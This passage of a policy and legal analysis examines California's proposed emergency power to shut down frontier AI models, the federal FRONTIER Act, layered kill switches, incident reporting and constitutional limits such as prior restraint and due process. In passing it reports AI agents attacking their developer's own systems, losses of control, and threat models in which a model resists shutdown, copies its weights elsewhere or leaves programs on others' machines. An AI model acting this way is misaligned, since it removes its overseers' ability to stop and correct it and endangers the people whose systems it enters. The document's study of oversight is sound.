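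Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, a limit that the FRONTIER Act lacks. If a bypass affected only questions about viruses, for example, they would have to consider blocking those questions before taking the whole service offline. They would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

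It is unclear which official would sign the order. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives developers' incident reports and coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. However, it would then investigate an emergency in which it had made the main decision. The legislature could avoid this by assigning the inquiry to another body. It should also set an expiry date for the order, because officials who have shut down a model will find it safer to say the danger continues than to risk wrongly declaring it over.

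### A judge after the order

An order would take effect immediately and normally remain in force during a court challenge, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to wait 45 days before bringing an ordinary challenge. If California's legislature keeps developers' right to go to court immediately, a mistaken order might last days instead of weeks.

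The plan would also change what happens when a judge is unsure. Today Bonta has to persuade a court to stop a release, so a judge who can't tell which side's experts are right will probably let it go ahead. Under the plan, the model would already be offline by the time of the hearing, and an unsure judge would probably keep it offline. This is the main advantage of acting before a hearing, and also the main drawback for a developer whose model is safe.

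An early hearing does little to help a developer that can't see the evidence against it. According to Anthropic, Commerce officials gave it only verbal evidence before they took Fable 5 offline in June. California could require officials to give the developer and the court the test results within a day, with any dangerous details under seal.

### Making a shutdown work

According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the report describes a "kill switch" with several layers. A developer can close one customer's account, cut off a model's internet access, disable all its agents, refuse every request or stop the machines it runs on. It can also halt training. Each step affects more people than the one before, so a requirement to use the least restrictive measure makes sense only if the developer can carry out the milder ones separately.

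Switching off a model stops its agents from making decisions, because they depend on the model for each step, but it doesn't remove programs they have already installed on other people's computers. A complete plan would also include finding those programs, cancelling any stolen passwords and warning the owners of the affected machines.

Developers would have to test their plans in advance, and an independent evaluator would check them. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* lists three possible failures they would have to examine: the model might resist shutdown, it might copy its weights to another computer, or an outsider might get into the shutdown controls. Wiblin supports the plan and hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce risks from AI. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems in July, which makes the first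 two failures more plausible. A shutdown control on the same network as those agents would have been a poor safeguard.

Cloud providers, which rent out computers in large data centres, would help carry out these plans. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that developers would have to prepare their containment procedures with these providers. A provider can cut off a developer's machines even if the developer's staff are locked out or refuse to act. SB 1047 would have required the operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's model. The new law should let officials serve an order directly on the provider, which might otherwise hesitate to break its contract with a major customer. But some developers own their data centres, so they have no separate provider that could step in.

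The report acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. Those servers might hold published weights, a stolen copy or a copy the model made itself. The report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

Cutting electricity would not be a reliable substitute. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to locate the right machines. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. A power cut might also disconnect other customers in the same building, whereas a cloud provider can usually switch off just one customer's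 machines.

Colgan and colleagues also complain that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. California's report, published three weeks later, partly addresses this with its tested plans. It offers much less for the hardest case, in which the developer has lost control and nobody knows where the model is running.

### Faster reports and licensed evaluators

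SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The plan would cut this to 48 hours, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Wiblin, it would also require developers to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. CalMatters notes that SB 53 generally requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophic risk materialises.

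The plan could greatly speed up reporting. OpenAI would have had about two days after discovery to tell the state about each of the more than 80 losses of control that it disclosed to Bonta's office. The 24-hour deadline is less useful in a dispute over a model's safety, because a developer that considers its model safe won't think it has an imminent risk to report.

Independent evaluators could fill this gap. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The report proposes going further by having licensed evaluators continuously assess every large developer and give the state their unredacted findings, so that the state would not have to rely on a developer's opinion of its own model.

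Developers usually hire their own evaluators, which makes independence a problem. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's agents in August, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. According to CalMatters, the report proposes that the state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that was not independent or competent enough, and should consider assigning evaluators to developers itself, as Anthropic's June framework suggested for high-stakes cases. Assigning evaluators would be simple with so few large developers, but Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth.

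Continuous assessment would also create a second way to stop a developer. Wiblin explains that developers would have to prove that they met the state's safety standards, and that a court could prohibit further model development until they did. This route doesn't require an imminent catastrophe, so it might matter more than the emergency order. A judge could halt work over a serious weakness that an evaluator found months before a release, when there was still time for a proper hearing.

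### Objections from both sides

The report proposes giving the state a reserve power to limit the share of computing power that a company devotes to automated AI research. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign AI Special Session thinks this is too cautious and wants a cap now, because by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late to act.

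The report's approach is more practical. A company could evade a cap by classifying AI research as something else, so the state first needs a good definition and reliable figures. Companies would have to disclose every quarter how they divided up their computing power. But the campaigners have a point about speed, because quarterly figures can be three months old and the state would need more recent ones to decide on a cap in time.

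Another criticism is that the report considers only catastrophes. It does not propose protections against discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, its coauthors reply that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks will make it easier to test models for other harms later. That is plausible for discrimination, which auditors can test for, but they would struggle to measure job losses by examining a model.

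The industry objected that SB 1047 would hold back innovation, and the same objection applies to this plan. Nick Maduros, who heads the agency that wrote the report, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This does not address the harm to a developer if the state takes a harmless model offline. The requirement to choose the mildest effective measure is a better reply, because it would at least limit the damage from such a mistake.

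Anthropic has welcomed the report. Tino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, said he was encouraged by the report's contribution on subjects such as independent evaluation, but his reported statement did not address the shutdown power. Cuéllar also co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

Another concern is that a governor could use the power for political reasons. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and he presented the report in Washington as an attack on President Trump's approach to AI. A governor in that position might shut down a model partly to look decisive, or spare one because its developer is a large local employer. The state is also suing OpenAI, so the company would have grounds to question the motives behind any order against it. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, thinks doing nothing is the greater danger.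 He said that a developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable, and they support a narrow power that requires written reasons and a quick hearing.

### One state and a nationwide service

California has more influence over frontier AI than any other state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Many of their data centres are elsewhere, but an order would apply to the company, and its engineers can switch off a server in Texas from an office in San Francisco.

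The order would also cut off users in the other 49 states, which creates a legal difficulty. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred limits on how far one state may interfere with it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge under this doctrine to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold within its borders, even when this affects producers elsewhere. The ruling offers less support to a state that tries to control sales made entirely outside its borders.

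California's position would be strongest against a developer in San Francisco, since the decisions about the model, and much of the work on it, are made in the state. It would be weaker against a company such as Microsoft, based in Washington state. Wiblin points out that California's laws can, within limits, apply to any company that does business there. The state could probably order Microsoft to stop serving Californians, but someone in Nevada could still use the model to make a biological weapon.

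A developer could try to avoid the law by moving its headquarters. Wiblin doubts that a company could move all its researchers within a few months, the period that most concerns him. It could do so over several years, though it would still want Californian customers. Congress could also override the state's law, but the FRONTIER Act in its current form would probably leave a state shutdown power in place.

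### How soon California could have a law

Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the recommendations within 30 days, before he left office. That was unlikely from the start. The previous legislature's session ended on 30 November, and all its unfinished bills lapsed. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that the new legislature was due to meet for at most two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

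By early December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom did not name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two related proposals. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned an executive order so that state agencies could begin preparing for the new laws. The order might save time on hiring and drafting rules, but the agencies would still need a statute before they could shut down a model under the plan.

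Becerra has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority", along with standards, independent verification and incident reporting. Wiblin notes with some concern that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research. The shutdown power therefore seems more likely to survive than the cap.

Even a willing legislature may be slow. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats have enough seats, but a few of them could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes. Laws passed in a special session need only a simple majority. Wiblin is right that they normally take effect about three months after the session ends, not immediately, as Newsom said. If Becerra called a session in January and it lasted a month, the power would exist by about May.

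### Three days under California's plan

In the hypothetical case, current law would let Bonta ask a judge to block the release if it would clearly break the developer's own safety framework. Otherwise, SB 53 would allow only a fine of up to $1 million.

Under the plan, the state might already have a licensed evaluator working with the developer. On the first day, officials could send that evaluator the tester's report and ask for an urgent check. If the evaluator reproduced the bypass, officials could give the developer until the next evening to repair it, block the affected questions or postpone the release. An order would be lawful only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger.

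If the developer refused, officials could serve an order on the second night. The developer would argue in court the next morning that any attack was months away and that a power to shut down a model did not include a power to forbid its release. The word "imminent" in the federal bills leaves room for the same argument about timing. The legislature could remove the argument about release by stating that an order may prevent one. Otherwise the state might have to wait until the model was public, which would be too late if the developer had published the weights.

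## Free speech and due process limits in the United States

A developer that received a suspension order from California or the Commerce Department could challenge it under the US Constitution as well as the statute. It might claim that the order censored speech, that officials had denied it a fair hearing, or that they were punishing it for its opinions. No court is known to have ruled on any of these claims in a case about halting a frontier model on safety grounds. The fair-hearing claim would probably fail against a well-drafted law, because courts have long let officials stop a dangerous activity and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The speech claim is harder to predict because judges have not settled whether a model's answers are speech.

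### Bans before publication

The First Amendment prohibits laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it takes place. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will almost never forbid it to print the article. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

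The Court had explained in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) what procedure a lawful system of prior restraint needs. Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed, but convicted him anyway. The Court overturned the conviction and required three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, so the exhibitor doesn't have to sue.
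2. Before the court rules, the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period, and only to keep things as they are.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Six years later, in a case about obscene imports, the Court set deadlines for these safeguards. Customs officers had to start court proceedings within 14 days of a seizure, and the trial court had to finish within 60 days after that.

If *Freedman* applied to frontier models, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably fail. A developer could have to wait 45 days before bringing an ordinary challenge, and it would have to bring the case itself. California's plan would allow an immediate challenge, but the developer would still have to bring it. Anthropic's draft bill fits *Freedman* best, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before the suspension began.

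*Freedman*'s safeguards don't apply to every permit, however. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large park events without them, because the rule had nothing to do with what anyone planned to say. The government would argue that a power to suspend dangerous models is just as neutral.

### Encryption code and the hydrogen bomb

The closest precedent for the Fable 5 order is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), which arose under the same body of export-control law. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Officials told him he needed an export licence because foreigners could read anything he posted online. A divided federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression, and struck down the licence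 requirement as a prior restraint without *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the court withdrew this opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A year later, a third appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did.

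Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify restrictions on publishing a model or offering it through an API as prior restraints. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI and want governments to be able to constrain it, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

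*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the government's best precedent. A magazine planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A federal judge blocked publication with a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He reasoned that the risk of contributing to nuclear war by wrongly allowing publication outweighed the harm of wrongly restricting the magazine's rights. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information.

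A judge might reason the same way about a model that can help someone make a virus. But *Progressive* was a trial court's decision that no appeals court reviewed. The government had also gone to court before publication, relying on a statute that specifically restricted information about nuclear weapons. The case therefore supports a judge's order based on evidence of a particular danger much more than it supports an official's order that no judge has seen.

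### Speech or a product's function

Recent rulings on AI have mostly left the main question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. The judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), another federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election videos because it restricted political parody made with AI, but the speaker in that case was clearly a person using a tool.

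The Supreme Court has come close to addressing the question only once. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's choices about what to show users as expression. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett asked whether those choices would still be expression if the company left them to an AI system.

A developer would have a good argument that a release ban is a prior restraint. People use models to write essays, study history and argue about politics, and an order taking the whole service offline would stop all of that. Developers also decide what their models should and shouldn't say. The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI involves many kinds of protected expression, which a government concerned about weapons could easily overlook.

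The government would reply that it was regulating what a product does. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers isn't expressing an opinion, and an order to stop it resembles a recall of faulty brakes. This argument is strong for cyberattacks and loss of control but weaker for biological weapons, because the danger there comes from the information the model gives people.

A court could uphold an order even if it treated the information as speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on training terrorist groups regulated only conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban covered people who communicated specialised advice, but it upheld the ban. A judge could likewise treat biological advice as speech, require strong reasons for suppressing it, and decide that the danger of an epidemic meets that standard.

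The government's burden would then depend on the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to content-neutral rules, requires an important interest and a measure that does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Under either test, a narrow order, such as one to block questions about viruses, would be much easier to defend than an order to take a general-purpose assistant offline.

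The TikTok litigation shows that courts will uphold a severe measure against one named service. Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law because it was narrowly tailored to a national security risk. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in January 2025 under intermediate scrutiny. But Congress had debated the law and TikTok had 270 days to comply, while a secretary who banned a model overnight would have a much thinner record to support the ban.

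### Stopping first and hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. Courts decide how much procedure a case needs with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man had lost his disability benefits without first getting an oral hearing. They weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much that risk would fall with more procedure; and the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won.

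In the hypothetical case, a developer whose model stayed offline for weeks would lose a lot of money and, unlike Eldridge, couldn't recover it later. The risk of a mistake is high when officials rely on one disputed report. But the government would have a very strong interest in preventing a biological attack. A brief opportunity to reply would reduce the risk of a mistake with little burden on the government, since the developer's engineers might show within a day that the bypass did not work. With three days left before the release, officials would struggle to explain why they couldn't wait a day.

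In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an emergency law that required federal inspectors to close a mine immediately if it endangered the public or was likely to cause significant and imminent environmental harm. The mining companies wanted a hearing first, but the Court found that the statute defined the danger clearly enough to limit the inspectors' discretion, and that the companies could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Inspectors had made some mistakes, but the Court held that these did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

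The mining law allowed those mistakes to be corrected quickly. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the company could challenge a refusal in court. A closure order generally lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing near the mine. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent deadline is 14 days, and a developer ordinarily can't challenge a refusal in court while the order is provisional.

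Two other Supreme Court cases help show how long regulators can delay a hearing after a suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but that the law was invalid as applied to him because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He might have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, the Court allowed regulators up to 90 days to hear and decide a suspended banker's case. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found reason to suspect him.

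On this evidence, the 45-day length alone probably does not violate due process. The FRONTIER Act is weaker in letting the secretary review his own decision and in not requiring anyone outside the department to check the evidence first. Congress could fix the second problem by requiring a licensed evaluator to confirm the danger, which would provide some of the independent check that the grand jury provided in *Mallen*. The timetable is much more vulnerable under *Freedman*, so its survival may depend on whether the court considers a model's output speech.

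Due process can also entitle a company to see the evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms should have received the government's unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 order.

### Two rulings on the same quarrel

Officials act unconstitutionally if they use even a lawful power to punish speech. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this limit in 2026. On 26 February, Amodei publicly explained why the company would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March, Hegseth formally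 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

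Lin found strong evidence of motive in what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon complained in a memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's military contracts had contained the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. The memo was the government's whole justification, but it came after two of the three measures.

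She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The memo assumed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, and could have corrected the error if officials had asked. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the memo's claim.

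The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of those views for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. The majority also accepted a hearing held after the exclusion, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

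The rulings conflict less than they seem. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems and contracts, whereas Lin also considered an order to every agency and a boycott of unrelated business. A contract dispute explains why a customer would stop buying, but not why it would try to stop other companies from buying. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in March. Punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, but insults such as "WOKE COMPANY" suggest that Anthropic's opinions mattered too.

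Lin's injunction against one set of measures is permanent, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that "the government only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

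Neither ruling concerned a suspension order, but Lin's reasoning would apply to one more directly. She gave the government less leeway because it had acted as a regulator as well as a customer, and an order to stop selling a model to the public is plainly regulation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would still help officials who said they had acted because a developer refused a request, as long as they did not mention the developer's opinions.

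A developer can also object to arbitrary treatment without proving a bad motive. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal decision that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence. A developer could argue, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that other models still on sale gave the same help. The agency would not have to act against every company at once, but it would need a reason for starting with that developer. This argument is harder to use against export controls, which are largely exempt from the Act.

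### Safeguards and their cost in days

A company can still sue if the government doesn't publish its reasons, despite the Cato Institute's claim that it cannot. Anthropic won in California partly because officials had insulted it on social media. The next administration might be more discreet, and a company could then suspect retaliation but be unable to prove it. Cato also worries about "jawboning", in which officials use threats to obtain an agreement that looks voluntary. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the group to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. Such pressure is hard to prove when it happens in private calls.

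In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that this improvised system may be worse than formal licensing, which he also opposes. A licensing agency must at least give public reasons and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with the libertarians that the administration's supposedly voluntary scheme amounts to licensing. thezvi would accept prior restraint for the most capable models if the procedures were formal and hard to abuse.

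Published thresholds would make it harder to punish a developer for its politics, because officials would have to connect any order to a defined danger. An agency might need months to write the thresholds in advance, but they would not delay action in an emergency. They could miss a new kind of danger, so the law would need a general category for serious unforeseen risks, which would restore some of the discretion that the thresholds were meant to remove.

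Written findings would take a few hours if officials already understood the evidence. Officials should use them to identify the danger, explain why a milder measure would not work and respond to the developer's reply. Officials can still write a pretext, as Lin found the Pentagon had. But a judge can test a reason recorded before the order more easily than one that government lawyers produce months later, and could compare it with how officials had treated similar models.

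A court's approval would best answer the prior restraint objection. It would also take the longest, although the *Progressive* case shows that a judge can issue a temporary order very quickly. The greater risk is that an unsure judge will refuse. Congress could avoid most of the delay by letting officials act first and requiring them to apply to a judge within a few days. American surveillance law works this way in emergencies, when the attorney general can authorise surveillance but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the suspension lapsed unless the government applied on time, the developer would not have to start the case, and the judge could see the evidence within a week instead of after 45 days.

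### The disputed bypass before a federal judge

If the commerce secretary in the hypothetical case used the FRONTIER Act on the second day to stop the release, the developer could go to court the next morning, but only with a constitutional claim, such as that the Act allows an unlawful prior restraint.

The judge would probably let a narrow order stand for a few days, because keeping the model unreleased while experts checked the report is close to the brief pause that *Freedman* allows. The judge would be much more likely to strike down an order blocking the entire model for 45 days, especially if the bypass affected only questions about biology.

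If the developer planned to publish the weights, its speech claim would be somewhat stronger, because publishing a file resembles Bernstein's plan to publish his code. The government's case for a pause would also be stronger, because nobody could undo the publication. An unsure judge would probably reason as the *Progressive* judge did and guard against the mistake that could not be corrected.
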